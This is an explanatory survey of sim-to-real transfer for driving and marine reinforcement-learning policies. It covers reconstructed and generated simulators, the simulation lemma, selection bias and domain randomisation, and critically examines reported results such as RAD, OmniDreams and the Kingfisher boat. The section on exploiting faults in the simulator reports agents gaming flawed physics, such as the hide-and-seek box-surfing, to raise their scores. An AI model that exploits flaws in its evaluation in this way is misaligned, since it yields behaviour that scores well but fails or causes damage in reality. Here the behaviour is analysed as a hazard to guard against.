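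The Geometric Observation Bridge uses a segmentation network to label the image from a single front camera. A geometric formula then projects the labels onto a flat ground plane to make a top-down map with 14 layers, one for each category. The map covers 20 by 20 metres centred on the van, so it reaches only ten metres ahead of the van's centre. Because the formula assumes flat ground, it misplaces anything above the road surface, and the whole map shifts on a slope or when the van's nose dips under braking.

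With the Physics-Aware Action Mapping module, the policy commands a path curvature κ and a speed instead of steering and throttle positions. The module converts curvature to a steering angle with δ = arctan(Lκ), where L is the distance between the axles, and a conventional feedback controller holds the speed. Moving to another vehicle requires new values for L, the maximum steering angle and the controller's settings, but no retraining. Calibrating the camera and controls takes about half an hour.

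In Two-Phase Progressive Training, the policy trains in CARLA for a million steps with the new actions and the perfect map, then for another 500,000 steps with maps that the first module makes from simulated camera images. Training was unstable when Huang and colleagues introduced the new actions and the generated maps at the same time.

The real-time deployment pipeline runs the whole loop 20 times a second and takes the route from a GPS recording. Its safety layer capped the speed at 15 km/h in initial testing and stops the van if, for example, the camera feed fails.

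Huang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the reward that the policy earns in reality:

J_real ≥ J_sim − C₁ε_seg − C₂ε_pid − C₃δ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_seg is the segmentation error, ε_pid is the error in following the commanded path, and δ is the largest distance allowed between the distributions of observations in training and in reality. That distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The C terms are constants.

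The last term makes the guarantee very weak in practice. In the detailed version it is 2R_max δ/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward possible in one step. With the γ of 0.98 used in training, this comes to 5,000 R_max δ. The total discounted reward can only lie between −50 R_max and 50 R_max, a range of 100 R_max, so once δ exceeds 0.02 the term is larger than the whole range and the guarantee rules out no result. Segmented views of a simulated town and a real street almost certainly differ by more than that.

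The new interface already reduces performance in the simulator. Huang and colleagues converted DriveVLM-RL and two other policies in the same way and tested them in CARLA, where they finished only 20 to 27% of routes without a collision or intervention. DriveVLM-RL did best, at 27%, and its collisions had the lowest average impact speed, at 1.5 km/h.

Its training figures also show that collisions per episode can be a misleading measure. That rate rose only slightly, from 0.27 before the conversion to 0.30 after it, but the average distance driven per episode fell from 236 metres to 86. By the paper's own measure, collisions per kilometre more than doubled, from 9.7 to 22.4.

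The policy drove the van through car-following, obstacle-avoidance and stop-sign scenarios with no training on real-world data. These tasks were narrower than the CARLA routes, where the policy shared the streets with 80 cars, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. Huang and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It shows that a policy trained only in a simulated town can control a real van at low speed, but gives little evidence of how often the policy would fail in traffic.

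### Rebuilding recorded streets

Segmentation discards information that a driver might need, such as whether a brake light is on or where a pedestrian is looking. A simulator can instead produce full images from recordings of real streets. In 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and transparency until views of the blobs match the recorded images. It can then render the scene from nearby positions that the camera never occupied.

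*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a policy that drives directly from camera images. The team collected 2,000 hours of human driving and rebuilt 4,305 short clips of dense, risky traffic, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing.

The network first learns to detect lanes, signals and other road users in images. It then learns to imitate the human drivers, so that it doesn't begin trial and error with random driving. Finally, it trains by reinforcement learning in the rebuilt scenes, with one imitation update for every four reinforcement updates to keep its driving close to a human's.

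The reward consists only of penalties. The policy receives one when the vehicle hits a moving obstacle, hits a fixed obstacle, strays too far from the human driver's path or points too far away from the path's direction. Each of these events also ends the episode.

Gao and colleagues compared RAD with three earlier policies that learned by imitation. The table gives the share of test runs that ended in a collision for each policy and for two variants of RAD that used only one kind of update in the final stage.

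| Policy | Moving obstacles | Fixed obstacles | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.273 | 0.062 | 0.335 |
| GenAD | 0.299 | 0.042 | 0.341 |
| VADv2 | 0.240 | 0.030 | 0.270 |
| RAD, imitation only | 0.211 | 0.018 | 0.229 |
| RAD, reinforcement only | 0.128 | 0.015 | 0.143 |
| RAD, four to one | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.089 |

RAD's collision rate is a third of the best earlier policy's. It is also about 60% lower than that of RAD's own imitation-only variant, a more informative comparison because the two share a design. But RAD was tested in the same kind of rebuilt scenes used for its reinforcement training. It had practised with these rendered images and simplified physics, while the imitation policies had learned only from recordings, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the simulator. All the results come from simulation and don't show how RAD would drive a real car.

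The rebuilt scenes also get worse away from the recorded path. If the cameras never captured the far side of a parked van, a view from there contains blur, holes or floating fragments. The weak points that Gao and colleagues list are unobserved views, low light and pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk. They end an episode after a large deviation partly because the images usually become too noisy to learn from. The policy therefore gets no practice at recovering from a large error, which it might need to do on a real road.

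RAD computes the car's motion with the kinematic bicycle model described earlier, which does not include tyre slip. Its scenes can therefore show a wet street while the car grips as if the road were dry.

### Generating scenes with world models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a vehicle's sensors would show next, given the vehicle's actions. It can fill in places that no camera recorded, but the result is a plausible guess.

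NVIDIA trained OmniDreams, a model that generates video, on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. The model's inputs are a starting image, a text description of the weather and light, the frames it has already generated, and a simple map with lane lines and a box for each road user. A separate simulator updates the map as the policy drives. The text description changes only the appearance of the scene, so snow in the picture doesn't make the road slippery unless engineers also change the physics.

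NVIDIA checked the realism of OmniDreams by comparing it with NuRec, another of the company's simulators, which is based on Gaussian splatting. Four driving policies each drove 501 scenes in both simulators, for 20 seconds per scene. Ranked by total collisions and departures from the road, the policies came out in the same order in both. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* calls this direct evidence that the generated world is a faithful stand-in for the real one.

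That reading is generous. Three of the four policies were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so any usable simulator should rank them in much the same order. The count included only incidents within four metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best and a world model adds least. The comparison also used NuRec, another simulator, in place of real driving, so it shows only that two simulators agree.

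The video distance rose sharply for NuRec further from the recorded path, but much less for OmniDreams. This is good evidence that OmniDreams keeps producing road-like video, but it can't show whether a car was really hidden behind a van.

OmniDreams's video also got worse over a 20-second run, with the video distance rising from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. In the comparison with NuRec, the policies could change their plans only every 533 milliseconds, to match the blocks in which OmniDreams generates video. A car at 50 km/h travels more than seven metres in that time, so the simulator, rather than the policy, could be the cause of a late reaction to a child in the road.

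The self-driving taxi company Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's version produces lidar data as well as video, and engineers can control the car's actions, the scene's layout and the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. Real lidar recordings of elephants in traffic are rare, so there is little to check such a scene against. The announcement gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder pointed out in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars have never seen*.

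*GAIA-2* (2025), which describes a world model from the British self-driving company Wayve, argues that driving simulation needs fine control over the scene as well as good images. Wayve claims that simulated tests with its successor, GAIA-3, closely match real driving results and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests has fallen fivefold, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Agreement with road results is the right test, but a company's summary of early studies is weak evidence of it. EVMagz reports that Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to establish whether such models can support formal safety evaluation.

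Waabi, a self-driving truck company, recommends a more demanding check, which is to drive the same scenario in simulation and in reality and compare the results. It argues that comparing overall distributions of speed or hard braking gives only a general indication. The Kingfisher's averaged gaps had the same weakness. Paired runs are practical for ordinary manoeuvres on a test track but not for tornadoes, so world models are hardest to check in the rare events that make them attractive.

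### Other drivers and other ships

More realistic images don't make simulated traffic behave more realistically. OmniDreams draws other road users where its map places them, and their paths may come from a recording. In RAD, all other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the policy does.

Suppose a recorded driver went through a junction with another car close behind. If the policy brakes there for a pedestrian, the replayed car doesn't slow down and hits the policy's car. The policy receives a penalty for a collision that a real driver following it might have prevented by braking. RAD's training also includes a term that makes acceleration more likely when a collision comes from behind. In replayed traffic, this could teach the policy to brake less than it should.

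Rear collisions can make up most of the collisions counted in simulation. When NVIDIA tested its Alpamayo 1.5 policy on 574 reconstructed scenes, it counted collisions in 6.9% of runs, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of that. Following cars that fail to react would produce this pattern, but so would a policy that brakes without good reason, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which. Replaying recorded traffic can also make driving too easy, because a recorded gap stays open while the policy moves into it.

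Simulated traffic reacts to other vehicles, but according to a model of how people drive. SUMO, a common traffic simulator, uses formulas for following distance and lane changes. Other simulators use neural networks trained on recorded driving, or fill the road with copies of the policy under training. These copies can learn habits that work among themselves but surprise human drivers. Errors in modelling other drivers matter a great deal for traffic-smoothing cars, whose benefit depends on how the drivers behind them respond.

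Researchers often score modelled traffic with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) explains that the challenge compares the statistics of eight-second simulated runs with those of over 570 hours of recorded human driving. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) claims to be the first large-scale evaluation of a widely used formula-based simulator on this benchmark. A good score means that the traffic resembles ordinary driving over a few seconds. It gives little information about how people respond to a car that suddenly swerves, because human drivers rarely swerve in the recordings, while an exploring policy may swerve often.

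Ships need longer simulations, because an encounter can take many minutes and a large vessel turns slowly. International rules specify which vessel should give way, but skippers also negotiate by radio, misread each other and sometimes ignore the rules. Recorded traffic usually comes from position signals that larger ships broadcast but many small boats don't, so a replay of a busy harbour may contain no kayaks. ASVSim lets researchers add other vessels and choose their speed and behaviour, so the realism of the traffic depends on how well the researchers understand how skippers act.

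### Onboard control networks

Some researchers train agents to defend the network connecting a vehicle's or vessel's machinery, rather than to steer. On a ship, this network is part of the operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as engines, pumps and rudders. The agent observes alerts from intrusion detectors, chooses actions such as disconnecting a controller or restoring its software, and earns reward for keeping the attacker out. Simulators for this work commonly reduce the network to a set of machines that are either clean or compromised, with a fixed probability that each attack succeeds. Such models omit the timing of control messages, faults that look like attacks, attackers who change tactics in response to the defence, and the ship's motion. Disconnecting a compromised rudder controller may therefore earn full reward in simulation, even though it could run a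 real ship aground in a narrow channel.

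## Why small simulator errors can produce unsafe policies

Small simulator errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole trip, because each step starts where the last one ended. If a simulated boat drifts two centimetres too little, the next step begins in the wrong place, and the policy may choose a different command from there. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on the total error. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

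### The simulation lemma

Tangri and Calliess give a version for safety costs. It takes one fixed policy π and compares its expected cost in two environments, the real one and the simulated one. The two have the same states, actions and costs, but episodes may start differently and actions may have different results:

| J_real(π) − J_sim(π) | ≤ c_max/(1 − γ) × ( ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ) )

The symbols are:

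- J_real(π) and J_sim(π), the policy's expected total cost in each environment (J stands for cost here, not reward);
- c_max, the largest cost possible in one step, where the smallest is 0;
- γ, the discount factor;
- ε₀, the difference between the real and simulated distributions of starting states;
- ε_T, the difference between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy meets in the simulator.

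Both differences are total variation distances, which run from 0 to 1, like the distance in the reward guarantee for the Ford van. Each is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome. An ε_T of 0.001 means, roughly, that the simulator gets the next state right 999 times out of 1,000.

The proof replaces the real world with the simulator one step at a time. Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost in the real world from state s onwards. Each step has a cost of at most c_max, so V(s) is at most c_max + γc_max + γ²c_max + … = c_max/(1 − γ).

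Now imagine a run that follows the simulator for t steps and reality from then on, and another that follows the simulator for t + 1 steps. The rules differ at only one transition, so the expected costs differ by

γ^(t+1) × E[ Σ_s′ ( T_real(s′ | s_t, a_t) − T_sim(s′ | s_t, a_t) ) V(s′) ]

The sum inside the brackets is at most the total variation distance between the two predictions, multiplied by c_max/(1 − γ). Adding these differences over t = 0, 1, 2, … gives the total difference between an entirely real run and an entirely simulated one. The weights γ, γ², γ³, … sum to γ/(1 − γ), which gives the second term of the lemma. By the same reasoning, a mismatch in the starting states adds at most ε₀c_max/(1 − γ).

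Suppose the cost is 1 for each step that the vehicle spends in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Take γ = 0.99, identical starting states and ε_T = 0.001. The lemma then allows a gap of

100 × 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 9.9

on a scale whose maximum is 100. A policy with an expected cost of 5 in simulation could cost as much as 14.9 in reality, almost three times as much, although the simulator is wrong about only one step in a thousand.

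The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears twice, so its effect is squared: a longer horizon gives the simulator more steps at which to be wrong and more time for the effects of each error to accumulate. With γ = 0.995, the horizon doubles to 200 steps and the allowed gap rises fourfold, to 39.8. The guarantee for the Ford van was so weak because of this same squared factor.

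### How pessimistic the lemma is

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard proof of the lemma counts some of the simulator's error more than once. It adds the same share of misplaced probability at every step, so the total can soon exceed 100%. They instead track the share of probability on which the simulator and the real environment still agree. If the error is at most ε in every state, that share is at least (1 − ε)^t after t steps.

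With a per-step error of ε = 0.001, the two distributions can therefore differ by at most 63% after 1,000 steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a simpler bound, the per-step error times the number of steps, capped at 100%, which gives 100% in this case.

In the worked example, the improved formula lowers the bound on the gap only from 9.9 to 9.0. It helps more when the simulator is less accurate. With an error of 0.02, the original lemma gives a bound of 198, nearly twice the highest possible cost, while the improved formula gives about 66.

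Lobel and Parr also prove, using a two-state example, that no formula based on the same information can do better. In terms of penalties, a simulated boat stays in a safe state for ever, while the real boat has a one-in-a-thousand chance of running aground at each step. Once aground, it receives a penalty of 1 at every later step. The simulated boat's overall penalty is 0 and the real boat's is 9.0. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how engineers train a simulator, because a sharper analysis of the gap won't provide it.

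Real gaps are often far smaller, because the example assumes that every error does permanent harm. A gust missing from the simulator may push a boat towards its target as easily as away from it, and the policy can usually steer back. For the Kingfisher, most simulated results were close to those on the water.

Total variation also ignores distance. If a simulator with no randomness puts the boat one millimetre from its true position, the two predictions don't overlap and the error is 1, exactly as if the simulator had put the boat on land. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) has a version of the lemma that measures how far apart the predictions are. For a system without randomness, it limits the gap in total reward to

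ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_dyn / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) )

Here ε_rew is the error in the reward and ε_dyn is the error in the next state. The L terms are sensitivities. L_r is the most the reward can change for a small change in the state or action, and L_π and L_f are the corresponding limits for the policy's action and the next state.

The product L_f(1 + L_π) limits how much a small displacement can grow in one step. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) is about 9 when the product is 0.9 and 100 when it is 1.0. From about 1.01, the formula gives no limit. A policy that reacts sharply to small changes has a larger L_π and therefore a weaker guarantee. The formula is also pessimistic because it counts every reaction as enlarging the error, while good steering usually shrinks it.

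### Picking the policy that looks best

The lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance, but training selects policies that score well in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the best real one by up to twice the gap for a single policy. The gap can double because the simulator may underestimate the performance of the policy engineers should have picked and also overestimate that of the one they did pick.

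The policy that scores best in the simulator is more likely to be overrated than underrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

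Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and each one's simulated score has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest score will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. With 100 policies the figure is 2.5, and with three it is 0.85.

By the same arithmetic, some policies can look safe even when all of them are unsafe. Suppose all 1,000 policies have a real expected cost of 5, the limit is 2.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. About six will appear to meet the limit, and the one that looks safest will have a simulated cost of about 1.8. Repeating the simulated tests won't correct this if the error comes from the physics, because the same wrong physics lowers the simulated cost of the same policies each time.

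The figure of 3.2 is only an illustration, because errors in a real simulator are not independent. Two policies that steer almost identically will have almost the same error, so there are fewer independent candidates. An error that raises every policy's score equally does not change which one is selected. However, a learning algorithm tries more than 1,000 candidates as it adjusts thousands of network weights, and each adjustment can move the policy towards behaviour that the simulator scores too highly.

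Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. They consider domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many versions of a simulator with different masses, friction and so on. If ξ₁ to ξ_n are the settings of n randomly chosen versions and θ is the policy's weights, then

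E[ max_θ (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξ_i) ] ≥ max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

where J is now expected reward. The left side is the average score of the policy that wins in training, and the right side is the best score that any policy can achieve across all possible versions. To see why the inequality holds, take the policy that is truly best. Its training score is correct on average, and training passes it over only for a policy that scores higher on those n versions.

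Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected winning score falls or stays the same as the number of versions grows. But the proof assumes that the real vehicle resembles one of the versions the engineers could have drawn. If every version lacks the Kingfisher's rate limiter, for example, adding more versions won't correct that error.

### Exploiting faults in the simulator

Training can also produce a policy that exploits a fault in the simulator. In hide-and-seek games that OpenAI ran in a physics simulator in 2019, agents learned tricks that would not work with real boxes and ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the floor, so the seekers learned to climb on a box, grip it and ride it to the hiders. The hiders learned to exploit the simulator's contact physics to get rid of the ramps that seekers used to climb over walls.

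If the tyres in a vehicle simulator keep gaining grip at slip angles where real tyres lose it, a policy can learn to corner at speeds that would put a real car off the road. Muratore and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm will use flawed physics whenever this improves its simulated score, and that the resulting policy can damage the robot.

In the simulation lemma, this behaviour increases ε_T, because ε_T is an average over the states that the policy visits. Early in training, the policy may rarely reach the faulty part of the simulator, so ε_T is small. Once the policy has learned to exploit the fault for higher reward, it visits that part as often as possible. An error estimate made before training can therefore be correct at the time and still be far too low for the finished policy.

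A more accurate simulator doesn't always produce a better policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that, for systems with randomness, a simulator's predictive accuracy doesn't necessarily match how well policies trained in it perform in reality. A small error can ruin a policy if it creates a shortcut that works only in simulation, while a larger error does little harm if it affects only a manoeuvre that no policy would choose.

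A policy may learn behavior that works only because of an error in its simulator. Testing the policy in a second simulator, as the Kingfisher team did with Gazebo, should expose that behavior unless both simulators share the error.

### Why safety suffers more than average performance

A policy that earns 2% less reward on the road than in simulation is still good, but one whose expected cost is 2% over the limit is unsafe by definition. Training tends to leave a policy's expected cost so close to the limit that even an error this small can push it over.

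A car can be trained with a reward for speed, a cost for passing too close to obstacles, and a limit on the expected cost. While the expected cost is below the limit, the car can usually drive a little faster and still comply, so training increases its speed until the expected cost reaches the limit. The limit makes no difference if the policy with the highest reward already meets it.

If the simulator is as likely to overstate the cost as to understate it, a policy exactly at the limit in simulation has about an even chance of being unsafe on the real vehicle. Selection bias raises that chance. Tangri and Calliess point out that the gap between simulator and reality uses up the safety margin only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning it shows a lower cost than reality. A pessimistic simulator makes the policy more cautious than necessary, which lowers its performance but doesn't break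 the limit.

Engineers can leave a margin by training against a stricter limit, but the lemma shows that a guarantee requires a discouragingly large one. In the worked example, guaranteeing a real limit of 15 requires a simulated cost of no more than 5.1. If the real limit is below 9.9, the lemma provides no guarantee for any policy, even one with no simulated cost. This is why researchers turned to pessimistic training and to statistical tests before deployment.

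As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, constructed a simple example in which an arbitrarily small error makes a policy unsafe. The agent chooses once between two actions and then ends up for good in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. The table shows the probability of reaching the costly state, for an error ε of 0.01:

| | In every simulator | In reality |
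|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Action 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The cost limit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0.51. Training picks action 1, which earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. Only action 2 is safe. Domain randomisation doesn't help, because all the simulators are wrong in the same direction. The excess cost shrinks with ε, however, so the example shows how easily a policy can exceed the limit, not how much harm follows.

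As and colleagues used domain randomisation to train policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. The policies met their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the hardware, and the car often overshot its target. Policies trained more pessimistically stayed within the limits. The evidence is limited to five trials for the car and ten for the robot, but the team got the same result on the robot with a different learning algorithm.

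Engineers also have the least data for checking a simulator in dangerous states. They usually record a vehicle while a competent person or a trusted controller drives it, so the recordings contain few skids or near misses. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* observes that the classic lemma requires the simulator's largest error over all states and actions, which engineers can't readily measure. The survey gives a second version that uses the average error on the recorded data, but this version must add a term for how much the new policy's behavior differs from that of the policy that made the recordings.

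That extra term can be very large. Suppose a car simulator is perfect in ordinary driving but completely wrong when the tyres slide, which happens in one recorded step out of 10,000. The simulator's average error on the recordings is 0.0001, which looks excellent. For a racing policy that spends a tenth of its time sliding, the average error is 0.1, a thousand times larger, and the lemma gives no guarantee.

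An average penalty can also hide a rare but severe accident, even when engineers assign severe accidents a high penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for scraping a buoy and 1,000 for striking a swimmer. One policy scrapes a buoy on half its trips and never hits anyone, so its average penalty is 0.5 per trip. Another follows a tighter path, scrapes a buoy on 30% of its trips and hits a swimmer once in 10,000 trips. Its average penalty is 0.4, so it is safer by this measure.

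If the simulated swimmers always get out of the way, the second policy looks even better, at 0.3. A few hundred trips on the water would probably give the same figure, because the chance of a strike in 300 trips is about 3%. The lemma is of little help here because its bound grows in proportion to c_max. Raising the largest cost from 1 to 1,000 raises the possible gap in the worked example from 9.9 to 9,900, which is far too large to establish whether a policy meets a limit of 0.5.

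## Fitting and randomising the simulated dynamics

Engineers can reduce a simulator's errors with system identification, which means fitting its parameters to measurements from the real vehicle. Some error always remains, so they also train the policy across many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomisation.

### From measurements to the first real run

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework and Methodology for Reducing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Batista, Ro and colleagues (2024) followed the usual procedure with the Kingfisher litter boat, before they had found its rate limiter. They first drove the boat from rest at several fixed thruster commands and waited for its speed to level off. Thrust equals drag at a steady speed, so each run gives the drag at one speed. To measure drag in turns, they ran the two thrusters in opposite directions so that the boat spun on the spot.

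The next step was to fit a curve to these measurements. For forward speed u, the model is

drag = X₁u + X₂u²

The default values were 16.45 for X₁ and 2.94 for X₂, while the fitted ones were 0 and 17.26. At half a metre per second, the default values give 9.0 newtons of drag and the fitted ones give 4.3. At one metre per second, close to the boat's average speed on its nine-metre field runs, they give 19.4 and 17.3 newtons. Above about 1.15 metres per second, the default values give less drag than the fitted ones.

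The boat never moved sideways faster than 0.1 metres per second in these tests, so the team set its sideways drag to a high value by hand. The two coefficients of 99.99 mentioned earlier are those hand-set values, not the upper limit of a fitting routine.

Engineers can also fit many parameters at once to recordings of a moving vehicle. For the one-tenth-scale car in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, they used a long-horizon prediction loss. In its simplest form, the program starts the simulated car in a recorded state, gives it the recorded commands for H steps, and adjusts the parameters ξ to reduce

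L(ξ) = Σ ‖ x_k − x̂_k(ξ) ‖², summed over k = 1 to H

where x_k is the recorded state after k steps and x̂_k is the simulated one. A long run exposes errors that a single step hides. If the simulated car accelerates too hard by 0.05 metres per second squared, its speed after a fiftieth of a second is wrong by one millimetre per second, which sensor noise would easily hide. After two seconds, the car is ten centimetres too far ahead.

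After fitting the parameters, the engineers choose how much to vary them. Batista and his team let the Kingfisher's drag vary by 10% and its thrust by up to 50%, partly because thrust depends on battery charge. They also added noise to the sensors and commands, and pushed the simulated boats with random forces of up to about five newtons. Each policy then trained on 1,024 simulated boats at once.

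Before the field trials, the researchers ran the finished policies in Gazebo. This check was only partly independent, because they had adapted the water forces in the training simulator from a Gazebo plug-in and gave both simulators the same fitted values. The test could reveal a programming error, but not a wrong drag formula. The policy trained on default values was the worst both in Gazebo and on the water, but its faults were exaggerated in Gazebo, where it took 15.4 seconds to reach a target six metres away, compared with 7.3 seconds on the water.

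In *AquaOrbit*, Yao, Leng and colleagues (2026) report failures on hardware that had not appeared in Gazebo, their second simulator. Their policy makes an underwater robot circle a printed marker while keeping its camera on it. They took drag and added-mass values from an open-source simulator of the BlueROV2, rather than fitting them to their own robot, and multiplied them by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. In Gazebo, with the water forces fixed at the most difficult end of that range, the policy completed all 40 trials, half of them with a moving marker.

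In an indoor pond, the robot completed 29 of 35 attempts. Three of the six failures happened at the lowest point of the path, where the robot touched or nearly touched the floor and lost sight of the marker. A fourth happened when the marker approached too quickly, and a fifth when the marker fell off its mount. Training with a wider range of drag values in simulation probably wouldn't have prevented any of these five.

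### How wide to make the ranges

As a formula, domain randomisation looks for the policy weights θ that solve

max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where J(θ, ξ) is again the expected reward in a simulator with settings ξ, and p(ξ) is the distribution that the engineers chose. Each simulated vehicle usually gets new settings at the start of an episode. The policy cannot see them, so one set of weights has to work for all of them.

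A narrow randomisation range can exclude the real vehicle's dynamics. If the Kingfisher team had kept the default drag and varied it by 10%, the training values at half a metre per second would have run from 8.1 to 9.9 newtons, while the fitted value is 4.3. Even halving the default would have given 4.5 newtons. Scaling also can't correct the shape of the default drag curve, which is wrong.

A wide range can instead make the policy more cautious than conditions require. Suppose a car must be able to stop within 20 metres, and its policy can't tell how slippery the road is. The stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. If μ is always at least 0.9 in training, the car can drive at up to 68 km/h and still stop in time. If μ can be as low as 0.3, the limit is 39 km/h, even when the road is dry. But a car trained on the narrower range could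 reach a road where μ is 0.3 at 68 km/h, and it would then need 60 metres to stop.

Including icy roads in training doesn't guarantee a cautious policy, because training maximises average reward. Suppose driving fast earns 10 points on a dry road and loses 100 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 6 on either. Fast driving has the higher average unless more than about 3.6% of the simulated roads are icy. Engineers therefore influence how much risk the policy takes when they choose how often each condition appears.

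Engineers set many randomisation ranges by rules of thumb. *TC-Driver* (2022), which concerns the same class of small racing car, describes one for tyre friction. The engineers found how far friction could move from its usual value before a model predictive controller could no longer finish a lap, then used half that distance as the standard deviation in training. Friction had a mean of 1.0489 and a standard deviation of 0.0375, so it was between 0.97 and 1.12 in about 95% of episodes. The rule keeps the task possible to learn, but it is based on what one controller can tolerate, which may have little to do with how slippery a real floor gets.

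The choice of what to vary also matters. Yao and colleagues varied drag from 0.5 to 1.5 times its original value but moved the centre of buoyancy by at most half a centimetre, whereas Chang's simulated docking vehicle missed its dock after a shift of 15 centimetres. Completions in Gazebo with a moving marker fell from 20 out of 20 to 16 when Yao's team stopped varying the starting positions and paths in training, and to 18 when they left out the simulated camera delay. They did not train a policy with a different range of drag, so their results don't show whether the range they used was a good choice.

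### Separating the two effects

The 2024 Kingfisher study is useful because the team trained four policies (with neither fitted values nor random thrust, with each alone, and with both) and ran all four on the water. The table gives their results for targets at 3, 6 and 9 metres. The energy index is the sum of the sizes of all thruster commands.

| Training | Time (s) at 3 / 6 / 9 m | Energy at 3 / 6 / 9 m |
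|---|---|---|
| Default values | 6.9 / 7.3 / 8.9 | 105.8 / 114.9 / 139.1 |
| Default values, random thrust | 4.6 / 6.5 / 8.1 | 77.8 / 105.4 / 131.9 |
| Fitted values | 4.5 / 6.4 / 8.2 | 74.9 / 88.6 / 123.3 |
| Fitted values, random thrust | 4.0 / 5.9 / 7.9 | 57.8 / 90.8 / 125.2 |

Averaged over the three distances, fitting alone reduced energy use by 20% and random thrust alone by 12%. Adding random thrust to the fitted simulator reduced energy use by only about another 5%, and that saving came entirely from the three-metre targets. At six and nine metres, adding it increased energy use by about 2%, although the boat arrived slightly sooner.

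That 2% penalty may come from preparing for thrusters weaker or stronger than the real ones, but it is small enough to be chance. Batista and colleagues tested on a single day with wind of at most 6 km/h, and limited battery life restricted them to a few targets. The 13.1% energy saving they highlight is between the two policies trained with random thrust, so it measures the benefit of fitting. The other forms of randomisation, such as the varying drag, appear to have been active for all four policies, so the table does not show their effect.

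### Adapting during the run

A policy that can work out the present conditions doesn't have to compromise between them. In the icy-road example, suppose 2% of roads are icy. Driving fast everywhere earns 7.8 points on average and driving slowly everywhere earns 6, but a car that always knew the surface would earn 9.92. In general,

E[ max_θ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

The left side is the average reward when the policy can be tailored to each condition, and the right side is the highest average reward that a single compromise policy can achieve.

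One way to adapt is to give the policy an estimate of the conditions, such as a water current calculated from the difference between where a boat should have gone and where it went. Engineers can also give the network a short history of observations and let it learn what to infer from them. The weights stay fixed on the vehicle in both cases, so this is still zero-shot transfer.

Both methods need time to gather evidence, and some conditions give little evidence until it is too late. A car cruising gently uses so little of its grip that its motion gives almost no information about how much is left. A network that learned in simulation to interpret its history may also misread a condition that was never simulated.

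Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Sea*, tested the history method on a 17-ton vessel. Their training simulator gave each episode a current with a random main direction and peak strength A:

v_current = A f(t) d_main + ε d_random(t)

Here f(t) varies between 0.8 and 1.0, d_main is the main direction, and the last term is a small random disturbance. The network takes recent observations and a map of the surroundings as input and selects one of 18 headings once a second. A safety mask removes headings that would soon cause a collision. Conventional controllers then steer the vessel to the selected heading and hold its speed at 10 knots.

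For the real trials, the team copied the coastline and fixed obstacles from the simulator, so these existed only on the computer's chart. Nearby ships were real and appeared through AIS, the position signals that larger vessels broadcast. An operator stayed in the cabin and could take over at any time. This is a sensible way to test a heavy vessel because cutting a corner too closely does no damage, but it also means the vessel never had to cope with shallow water or currents deflected by a real harbour wall.

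Cui and colleagues report smooth, collision-free runs in a coastal and a port scenario. A version trained without randomisation weaved along its path, and one without the history manoeuvred erratically and collided, presumably with virtual obstacles. These results suggest that randomisation and the history both helped, although the version without the history also had a simpler network, which could explain some of the difference.

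The strength of the main result is hard to judge because Cui and colleagues describe the water as congested but don't state how many runs they made, how many ships came close, how often the operator intervened or what the weather was like. In simulation, the policy failed in 7% of coastal runs and 10% of port runs. A policy that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of completing five runs in a row, so a few clean runs at sea would not show that it had become safer.

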